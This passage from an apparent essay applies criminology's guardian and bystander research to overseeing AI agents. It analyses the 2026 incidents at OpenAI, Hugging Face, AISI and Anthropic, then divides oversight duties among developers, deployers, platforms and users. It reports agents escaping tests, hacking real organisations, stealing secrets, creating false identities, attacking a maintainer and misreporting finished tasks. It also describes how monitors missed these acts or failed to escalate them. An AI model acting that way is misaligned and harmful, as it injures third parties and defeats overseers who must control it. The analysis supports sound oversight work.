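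On a street, this exaggeration may do little harm. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues asked 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students to scout a virtual neighbourhood for a house to burgle. Some met a resident absorbed in a phone call, while others met one who stared at them or walked over and asked whether he could help. The resident's presence deterred people, and his behaviour made almost no further difference. A guardian who would never act can therefore still prevent a burglary, because the burglar doesn't know the guardian won't act. Nobody can count on a guardian's mere presence to deter an AI agent, so with agents, errors in estimating who will act lead directly to harm.

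### Six influences on the decision

Reynald sorted the residents' explanations for their choices into six factors. People stepped in if they felt responsible for those around them, and held back if they thought it was a job for the police. Their view of the neighbourhood mattered too, and one man expected no help from anyone on his street. Several of those who intervened had training from security or police work. Residents also considered the risk to themselves, whether they had protection such as a dog or a walking stick, and whether they were physically able to intervene.

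All six have counterparts among the people who might stop an agent. The table gives examples for the maintainer, a moderator at the code host, and an employee of the firm who did not set up the agent.

| Factor | Maintainer | Platform moderator | Employee of the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Strong for her own project, weak for other people's | Part of the job, if the job description covers agents | "It's the engineer's agent" |
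| View of the neighbourhood | Did the code host answer her last report? | Do managers back staff who suspend accounts? | Did anything change after the last warning? |
| Training | Has dealt with agents' proposals before | Has practised on cases involving agents | Knows what the agent has permission to do |
| Risk | A public attack, or a flood of new proposals | A complaint from a customer whose agent was harmless | A quarrel with a colleague, or a delayed product |
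| Tools | Can close the change and block the account | Can suspend the account everywhere on the site | Can pause the agent, or can only ask someone else to |
| Competence | Can explain what is wrong with the code | Can judge code or find someone who can | Can tell a fault from normal operation |

The table can help identify what would stop someone from acting. An employee who knows the agent is misbehaving and wants to stop it can't if only the engineer holds the access keys. A moderator may have every tool she needs but leave the account alone because her manager reversed her last three suspensions. Adding up the cells would not give the probability that someone will act, because the interviews did not measure how much each factor counts.

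The factors also show why one person needs more than one estimate. Many residents were readier to step in when their own property or family was under threat, so 80% may not be too high for the chance that a maintainer closes a harmful change to her own project. She could also tell the code host, so that the agent doesn't move on to the next project. Among the residents, 64% would alert an authority at least some of the time (41% + 23%). I would start well below that for the maintainer's report, because it mostly protects strangers rather than neighbours.

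The risks of intervening are different online, where few people fear violence. *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) found that even people who intervene in public conflicts run a low risk of becoming victims. But people decide whether to intervene based on the danger they expect, which may be greater than the real danger. An agent attacked a matplotlib volunteer in a blog post for closing its proposal, and a maintainer who has heard about this may leave the next proposal unanswered.

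*Reactive guardianship* examined how young adults in Zurich weigh such fears. The 1,032 participants watched a 70-second video of sexual harassment and rated their willingness to intervene in various ways. They weighed their concern for others and their emotional reactions against the danger they perceived, and the balance influenced which action they said they would take. As in The Hague, the study measured intentions rather than actual behavior.

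Unlike the Zurich participants, who had a frightened victim in front of them, a maintainer who notices an unwanted code change can't see the people it may eventually harm, because they have not yet installed the software. She is therefore unlikely to feel much anger or pity, and although she isn't in much danger either, she may well do nothing because she feels no urge to act. For watchers in her position, an assigned duty has to supply some of the motivation that emotion gives bystanders in the street.

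### One witness among many

Hundreds of people may read the page where an agent proposes a change to a popular project. Psychologists have debated since the 1960s whether a victim is more likely to get help when more people are present.

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané invited students to a discussion over an intercom, during which one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Every student who believed nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed four others could hear it too. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a review of the research, describes many studies in which the presence of other people made an individual less likely to help.

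Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, instead asked how likely it is that at least one person helps, which matters more to the victim. They studied security camera footage of aggressive incidents in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents, and usually three or four people did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage included incidents that the police never heard about. Police files would have left out many conflicts that bystanders settled themselves, making bystanders look less helpful than they are.

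These findings are compatible because a victim can be likely to get help even when each bystander is unlikely to give it. If four of the twenty people around a fight helped, each had only a one-in-five chance of helping, yet the victim got help. Suppose that a maintainer who knows she is the only witness acts 80% of the time, and that each of three maintainers who know about one another acts only 50% of the time. If the three decide independently, at least one of them acts in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³), which is more often than the lone witness. If each one's chance of acting falls below about 42%, however, the problem is less likely to be handled than if the lone witness had seen it.

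Whether the drop is that large seems to depend on how alarming the situation looks. The British Psychological Society summarised a 2005 experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had someone sitting beside them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. If we suppose that two real witnesses would each have behaved like the accompanied participants, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them helps can be compared with the chance for a lone witness:

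| | One witness | Two witnesses, each | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| High danger | 44% | 40% | 64% |

A second witness helps the woman if the man looks dangerous, but leaves her much worse off if he doesn't. Most of what an agent does wrong on a code host is closer to the second case, because it doesn't look dangerous. A strange proposal with a polite explanation is easy to leave for somebody else, and by the time it looks like an emergency, its code may be running on other people's machines.

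The optimistic figure from the cameras also comes from places that differ from a code host in ways that probably matter. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* points out that the footage showed inner-city areas full of bars and restaurants, where some of the bystanders may have been drinking. The study was also correlational, so we can't conclude from it what effect adding bystanders would have. Everyone near a fight can see it and can see whether anybody has stepped in yet, but people reading the same web page can't see one another or any private report to the code host, so each can assume that somebody has already sent one.

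People might be more likely to act if the code host showed on a proposal's page whether anyone had reported it. A reader who saw that nobody had could no longer assume that someone else had taken care of it. The agent's deployer would also learn of any report this way, which may or may not be welcome.

### Watchers with and without power

Some watchers hold back because nothing they can do would make a difference. In *Informal Social Control*, Engel and Nagin used a game on an online research platform to test how much a guardian's power matters. Each player started with £6. One player could take £3 from another, who could not prevent it. In most versions, a third player, the guardian, could spend his own money to fine the taker. The researchers varied the largest possible fine and what fining cost the guardian.

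| Largest fine | Cost to the guardian of each £1 of fine | Players who took the money |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | – | 68% |
| £3 | £1 | 70% |
| £6 | £1 | 55% |
| £6 | 50p | 43% |
| £9 | 33p | 44% |

A guardian who could at most cancel the gain deterred nobody. Fewer people took only when taking could leave them worse off. Many guardians punished even though they gained nothing by it. They spent roughly the same amount whatever the price of a fine, so they punished almost three times as much when it was cheaper. When £1 of fine cost £1, they imposed 82p on average, and when it cost 33p, they imposed £2.25, which cost them 75p. This is a good argument for making a report to a code host take one click rather than twenty minutes, because volunteers probably also have a limited amount of effort to give.

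With two guardians instead of one, the average total fine rose from £2.25 to £3.32, even though each guardian fined about a quarter less (£1.66) than a lone guardian did. The bystander research would predict much the same for a group whose members hold back only a little. The takers took the money in 48% of cases with two guardians and 44% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

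The threat worked only on players who, in a separate test, cared less than most about other people's payoffs. The others took about as often with a powerful guardian as with none. An agent may be indifferent to fines, but the person or company that deployed it can expect to lose something. If a maintainer's complaint can get an account suspended, the deployer has a reason to check what its agent is doing. If she can only leave an annoyed comment, she has little power to deter it, like the guardian with the £3 fine.

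The game left out much of what makes guardianship hard. The stakes were a few pounds, nobody was in danger, and the guardian always knew who had taken the money. A maintainer facing an anonymous account often doesn't know whom to complain about, and until she does, she can't use a sanction, even one that is powerful and easy to impose.

### Whether AI agents report one another

Witnesses in a shared space are increasingly agents. A maintainer may use one to review incoming changes, and a company may run thousands side by side. Agents can read more than any human watcher, and if they also reported what they saw, they could make up for much of the human inattention in the earlier estimates.

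The largest test so far happened by accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was evaluating, and had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct using about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents noticed that the group was acting unethically. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried.

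The agents' reasons resemble those of the residents who stayed out of trouble. Some thought reporting was not their task. Some saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. Others raised the matter with the other agents on the board, as though the board were the proper authority. One of them posted a call for urgent containment there after finding a private key in some logs.

METR had to rely on an AI model to search the transcripts and summarise the reasons, and warns that such analysis is often unreliable. The search may have missed a few cases. The result also doesn't represent 1,200 independent refusals, because the agents ran on a handful of models and read the same messages. If one copy of a model decides that reporting isn't its task, other copies will probably decide the same.

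A more important limit is that most of these agents had a stake in the misconduct. They were looking for ways to pass the same kind of test, and the majority had joined the attack, so we can't learn much from their silence about how uninvolved agents would act. An agent that had no stake in the misconduct, and had instructions to report it and an address to report it to, might behave very differently. The incident gives no evidence either way, because these agents had no such address. It does show that an agent can notice wrongdoing, and even write that it is wrong, without reporting it.

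Human witnesses also failed to act. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's own report, points out that an OpenAI team saw agents communicating on a message board as early as late May but neither intervened nor told anyone higher up. Those employees had the training, tools and competence listed in the table above, so a watcher can score well on half the factors and still do nothing.

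On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, agents sometimes object to one another in public. *MoltNet* (2026) examined what happened when posts from a token-trading scheme spread into communities devoted to other subjects. Of the 30 affected communities that discussed the intrusion, 21 produced at least one complaint, as did 30 of the 60 unaffected communities that discussed the scheme. Like the nine-in-ten figure from the street cameras, these figures measure whether anyone spoke up, and they leave out communities where nobody mentioned the scheme. An individual agent's chance of complaining could therefore be very small.

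In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents responded to instructions from their peers. Of 39,026 posts, 18.4% contained language that might prompt another agent to act. Most replies on the site were neutral, but warnings made up a larger share of replies to posts with instructions than to other posts, which they interpret as a rudimentary form of social regulation.

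That reading is generous, because the method relied on keywords. A post counted as a possible risk if it contained a word such as "use" or "should", so even a recipe could count. A reply counted as a warning if it contained a word such as "unsafe" or "risky". Agents discussing computer security would produce many such posts and replies without correcting each other. The method also could not show whether any agent followed an instruction, or dropped one after a warning.

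A written warning works only if someone takes notice of it. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities of AI agents on Moltbook with similar human communities on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before language models became common. When a reply challenged an earlier comment, the commenter came back to the exchange 41% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook.

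Part of this gap comes from the measurement. The keywords used to identify challenges were right about two-thirds of the time on Reddit but only about a fifth of the time on Moltbook, so many of the supposed challenges on Moltbook needed no answer. Correcting for this shrank the gap in how often challenges got any reply from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. A large gap also remained when the comparison used only each Reddit community's first six months, to account for Moltbook being just weeks old.

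A separate experiment suggests that the agents' surroundings explain much of their silence. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same challenges while varying whether the model could see the text, got a notification or could take more than one turn. Signs of a correction, such as an apology or a clarification, appeared in 41% of GPT-5.4's responses when it saw the challenge, compared with 8% when it didn't. A notification helped less, and had a slightly negative effect on one model. Agents that can correct themselves may therefore fail to do so because nobody has arranged for them to read the criticism.

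None of the Moltbook studies counted how many agents recognised a problem and kept quiet, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an agent is to act once it notices one. Until someone tests a particular agent with planted cases, I would put its chance of alerting a human at close to zero, and I would count its public objections only if they reach someone who can stop the conduct. In the running example, a maintainer's review agent might post a sensible objection under the unwanted change, but the firm's agent may never load that page again, and the engineer doesn't know the page exists.

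## Comparing the estimates with the agent incidents of 2026

The estimates so far come from studies of Dutch streets, laboratory tasks and software testers. The incidents of 2026 offer a rough check on these estimates, because in most of the incidents people or monitoring systems had a chance to notice an agent misbehaving and stop it. A case can show whether nobody was watching, nobody recognised the trouble, or nobody acted, but not how often each failure happens, since the public rarely hears about agents that somebody stopped in time.

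### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The agents left their test environment during a test of hacking skills, but the report's timeline starts long before that.

On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the store became a message board. Around 26 May, the OpenAI team mentioned earlier saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The team didn't step in or tell anyone higher up.

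On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff who investigated traced it to a cybersecurity test and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents' activity knocked the store offline. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, launched a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet with a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

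OpenAI's staff had therefore seen signs of trouble about 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. The first time nobody acted, the second time the staff decided against acting, and the third time they repaired the damage and carried on. Human handlers were present and looking, and had recognised at least part of the problem, although Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the handler as absent because no automated monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Oversight failed at the last step, taking action, which 80% of the Dutch residents had said they would do.

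### Nine days to connect the two ends

Hugging Face was the guardian of its own systems, and its software detected signs of the attack but did not alert the person on call. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid, the software combined the first signals into a picture of an attack but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, places the failure slightly earlier and reports that the signals were never combined during the attack.

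OpenAI's timeline shows the agents active at Hugging Face over a weekend, from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. These accounts could all be true if software registered the attack on Saturday and people understood it on Monday, but no source confirms this. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Four weekends are weak evidence, but an estimate of whether someone is watching should cover the whole week. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

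A guardian with the right intentions and skills can still lose time when its tools' safety filters don't distinguish investigators from attackers. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events left by the attackers, too many to read by hand. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company then ran a model with freely available weights on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

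The disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, and Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on the 16th.) Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI, which had the records that would have identified them, did not know that its agents were involved.

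OpenAI received a new alert about unusual activity inside its own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in, and had found an OpenAI server name while investigating. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

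Sources disagree about the day OpenAI made the connection. Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI's security teams understood as soon as they read the disclosure of the 16th. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's detailed account of the cancelled credentials supports the 20th, but OpenAI also has the most to lose from the earlier date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the delay as a week and Tom's Hardware gives it as about ten days, but these figures are compatible because Fortune seems to count from the end of the attack and Tom's Hardware counts from its beginning.

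OpenAI also states that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the break-in. An earlier alert would have been valuable because the tests had little automated oversight. An OpenAI employee told TIME that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

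However, the claim concerns a replay of an incident whose outcome the company already knew, and it comes with no false-alarm rate. Staff had also already received a real alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, so another alert a day before would have helped only if they had responded differently. OpenAI now has a rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitor.

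### Three days unnoticed, one hour to stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

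On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the exercise began looking at the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, a far quicker response than OpenAI's. But the agents had started on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice the conduct. AISI says that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

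Other people prevented the worst of the harm. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI doesn't say in its summary when the maintainer refused, so the maintainer may have noticed the problem before AISI did.

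AISI reports how many runs it made, so we can calculate a rate. Seventeen of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5 runs. That means 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included an unsanctioned action. The runs were not independent, because agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. These rates measure misconduct by agents. To measure how good the watchers were, we would need to know how many people the agents approached and how many of them saw through the approach.

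### Searching the records afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

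Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests noticed anything while the tests were running. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything either. In one incident, an agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

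In another incident, the agent stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the incident's record, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

In August, while preparing records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first search had not covered. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that no comparable break-in remains undetected in those records, although a search for internet access will not find other kinds of harm.

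Explaining the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the agents had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had behaved recklessly. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those that read the agents' reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI incident because they treated the agent's claim to be in a simulation as true. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's monitor also reads agents' reasoning, so Anthropic's result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim for it, even though the two systems differ.

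### What outsiders found

Outsiders can also find agents' activity if it leaves public traces. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, studied the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents doing ordinary data retrieval probed public data services for weaknesses. The targets were a university library, a site for US public data and an Australian government health agency, and none of the attempts succeeded. Transluce also found similar behaviour as early as March and possible agent activity as early as November 2025, two months before the earliest incident any developer had disclosed. It linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing, which are weaker evidence than a developer's own logs.

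In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then looked for more such sites. A later Reuters story, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), reports that six independent investigations found more than ten further websites that nobody had disclosed. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 sites that agents had used between May and July. Reuters compared the activity to spam rather than hacking. The owners of these sites were place managers who had no obvious way of knowing that other sites had the same problem.

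In the matplotlib case, the affected party saw the first sign of the incident because the agent had sent its proposed change to the maintainers for approval. The maintainer who closed the proposal had authority over the code but not over the agent or its blog, and at first no outsider knew who could restrain the agent. This is the only incident in the Lemieux and Abouzeid collection in which an outside operator was running an agent in ordinary use.

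### When the owner relies on the agent's word

In the running example, the engineer is her agent's closest handler, and she might assume she can find out what it is doing by asking it. That assumption matters in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which tested six live agents with their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

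The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the computer showed that it had not. One agent was asked to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

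An owner who reads only her agent's summaries can look every day and still not recognise trouble. Someone else may also be directing the agent. Estimates of the chance that she notices trouble should give full weight only to checks of the code, the sent messages or the account itself, and less weight to checks of what the agent reports.

The researchers were trying to cause failures and needed only one success to report a case, so the eleven cases do not show how often owners lose control in normal use. The agents also resisted some attempts, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, and people often had to restart tasks by hand, so the agents probably received closer human attention than many do in ordinary use.

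### Where the chain broke

The table leaves out *Agents of Chaos*, because its watchers were provoking the agents they watched.

| Case | Who saw the first sign | Who understood it | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents before the break-in | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | Responders in part, on 27 June | Responders repaired the software store, 5–6 July | About 40 days from first sign to first action |
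| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face's software, apparently that weekend | Hugging Face's staff that week; OpenAI on 20 July by its own account | Hugging Face removed the intruders; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July | About 2 days at Hugging Face, 8 at OpenAI |
| AISI's exercise, from 25 July | AISI's security monitoring, 28 July; perhaps the maintainer before that | AISI's test team, starting within minutes | AISI stopped the runs; a maintainer refused the code; a member of the public isolated it | Up to 3 days to notice, 1 hour to stop |
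| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | PyPI's systems in one case; otherwise Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, which revised its view of the cause in September | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic stopped its tests | About 1 hour at PyPI, some 3 months for Anthropic's earliest case |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | Anthropic notified those affected | About 7 months |
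| Probing of public data services, from 25 May | Transluce, in public records | Transluce | Transluce published its findings | At most about 4 months |
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer, early 2026 | The maintainer | The maintainer | The maintainer closed the change | Before the change took effect |

Stopping an agent was usually quick once somebody understood the problem and decided to act. AISI needed an hour and Anthropic less than a day. Most of the delay came earlier. Nobody at Anthropic was reading the records as they came in, while people at OpenAI had read enough to worry but did not treat that as a reason to stop the agent. A faster way to stop agents would have saved little time at either company, except during the five and a half hours on 19 July.

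In several of these cases, outsiders were the first to notice the activity, or at least the harm. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, Transluce and the volunteers found activity that no company had disclosed, and the matplotlib maintainer received the unwanted change himself. But public cases exaggerate this pattern, because a company that catches an agent early can keep quiet, while an outsider who finds one has good reason to publish. Anthropic's review is a better check on whether victims usually notice, because the company searched its own records for cases, whether or not a victim had complained. The two organisations it had reached by July had noticed nothing, and PyPI's automated systems were the only outside monitor known to have reacted.

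Selection causes even more distortion in the second pattern, in which staff saw signals but did not pass them on. Suppose that staff see early signs of trouble in 100 tests and stop 90 of them. Of the ten that continue, one ends in a break-in. The public hears about that one, and every investigation of it will find ignored warnings, although staff acted nine times out of ten. OpenAI's three missed chances are therefore compatible with a much better general record. But they do prove that trained people with a duty to respond can understand a good part of what agents are doing and still let it continue. The 80% figure should therefore be tested for staff in that position before anyone relies on it.

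People with authority over a particular decision did well. The maintainer in AISI's exercise refused the code despite the false identities, and the matplotlib maintainer closed the unwanted change. Both had personal or assigned responsibility in Felson's sense. Careless approvals could easily go unnoticed, since a maintainer who accepts harmful code may never find out. This is less likely in AISI's case, because its staff examined all 122 runs from the agents' side and would probably have seen a successful attempt, but one maintainer's refusal is a very small sample.

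Authority alone was not enough, either. OpenAI's on-call staff also had a say over whether the test continued in June, but doing nothing had a different result. Code stays out of a project when its maintainer is unsure, busy or asleep, while agents keep running when the on-call staff are unsure. The same hesitant person would look reliable as a maintainer and negligent on call. An estimate of whether someone will act should therefore account for what happens if she doesn't, which a deployer or platform can often change without finding a better overseer.

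### The cases nobody knows about

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never reach the official record. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply it to AI agents and give reasons to think the figure is large. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a more careful reconstruction recovered. In late September, OpenAI was still reviewing its logs and expected the review to take months. It had been notifying dozens of third parties. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

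Companies decide most of what enters the record of agent incidents, and they have reasons to leave things out. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected cases from February to September 2026 for which they could find a first-hand source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's account. They excluded cases known only from the press and cases in which a person had directed the misuse. Both coded every case before comparing their decisions, and they gave separate ratings for their confidence that an agent had acted and their confidence about why. They were usually confident that it had acted but seldom confident about why. Careful coding can't correct for the selection of cases, and they say their collection contains none in which an agent in a similar position behaved well or a watcher quietly succeeded.

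Two cases include the total number of runs, and their rates are very different. Anthropic's first search found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted lesser actions as well as break-ins. Anthropic's search covered a much broader set of tests, and in many of them an agent may never have come near a real system. Someone who reviews agents' work by hand needs to know which rate is closer to her own, because she will find a problem in her first morning if it is one in 12 but may never find one if it is one in 23,500. Experiments on rare targets suggest that in the second case she will probably stop expecting to find any.

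Ordinary use also differs from the training and testing behind most of these incidents, and the differences have opposing effects on how often agents misbehave. Agents in these tests ran without many of the usual safeguards, often on tasks that invited hacking. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same exercise. Serious misconduct should therefore be much rarer in everyday use.

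When it does happen, though, the people watching may find it harder to reconstruct events. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could do so because they ran the agents themselves and had kept detailed records. The matplotlib maintainer had only a code proposal, a hostile blog post and an anonymous account. If a five-person firm's agent misbehaves on a code host, the firm may keep few logs, the model developer may see only requests to its model, and the code host may see only the public posts. Each would have part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did for nine days, but perhaps none would have the staff or a reason to put it together.

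## Dividing the duties among developers, deployers, platforms and users

When a firm, the developer of its model and a code host each hold part of the evidence about an agent, each may assume that someone else is combining it. A duty to prevent harm establishes in advance who must watch for it and stop it.

### What each party can see and stop

Giving a duty to someone who can neither see an agent's conduct nor stop it makes little sense. How much a developer can see depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so every request from an agent passes through them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

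| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to the model and its replies, across all customers | One deployer's access, or one kind of request from everybody | It sees nothing and can stop nothing after release |
| Deployer | The agent's instructions, permissions and full log, if it keeps one | Everything the agent does, by withdrawing permissions or access keys | It can also alter the model and remove its safeguards |
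| User | The agent's reports and approval requests, and the log if the product shows it | The current task, and the agent's access to her own accounts | Very little |
| Platform | What the agent does in the space, and similar conduct by other accounts | The agent's account, its speed and its rights there, but nothing elsewhere | Nothing |
| Affected party | Whatever reaches her | Changes to her own property, such as a code proposal | Nothing |

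In the running example, the developer could read the agent's proposals before the code host received them, but it would not know that the maintainers didn't want them. The code host can see one account approaching forty projects, but not whether the engineer asked for this. The firm has both the instructions and the record of what the agent sent. It can stop the agent everywhere, but it has to read the log to learn that it should. The developer could also stop the agent everywhere by cutting off the firm's access to the model.

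Open weights let deployers run a model without sending requests to its developer, the only party that could otherwise compare the agents of many deployers across many platforms. Many deployers pay another company to run the model, and that company can fill the gap because it sees the same requests that the developer of a hosted model would see. If a deployer runs the model on its own computers, no outside company sees the requests. A division of duties that relies on the developer's monitoring will therefore fail for some agents, and a maintainer usually can't tell which ones.

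### Five tests for assigning a duty

The table covers the first two factors to consider, control and knowledge. Lemieux and Abouzeid also consider resources, institutional role and how far a party could have foreseen its exposure to trouble. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) proposes a shorter test for liability: who could have prevented the harm, and who has the resources to remedy it. He would judge this by a party's access to information such as safety test results, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its money and technical skill.

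A party that can prevent harm may be able to do so only at great expense. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost.

Who can prevent a problem with the least work depends on how many agents are involved, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the engineer needs 15 minutes to limit her agent's permissions to the firm's own project. If she doesn't, forty maintainers each spend 15 minutes reading and closing an unwanted change, or ten hours in total. It is clearly less work for the engineer to prevent the problem than for the maintainers to deal with it. But if 10,000 firms run similar agents, their engineers will spend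 2,500 hours on the same setting, and some will forget it. A developer that also supplies the agent software might need 500 hours to make the narrow permission the default for everybody, so it could prevent the problem with less work than the engineers. The two duties are compatible, because the developer can provide a safe default and the engineer can take responsibility if she changes it.

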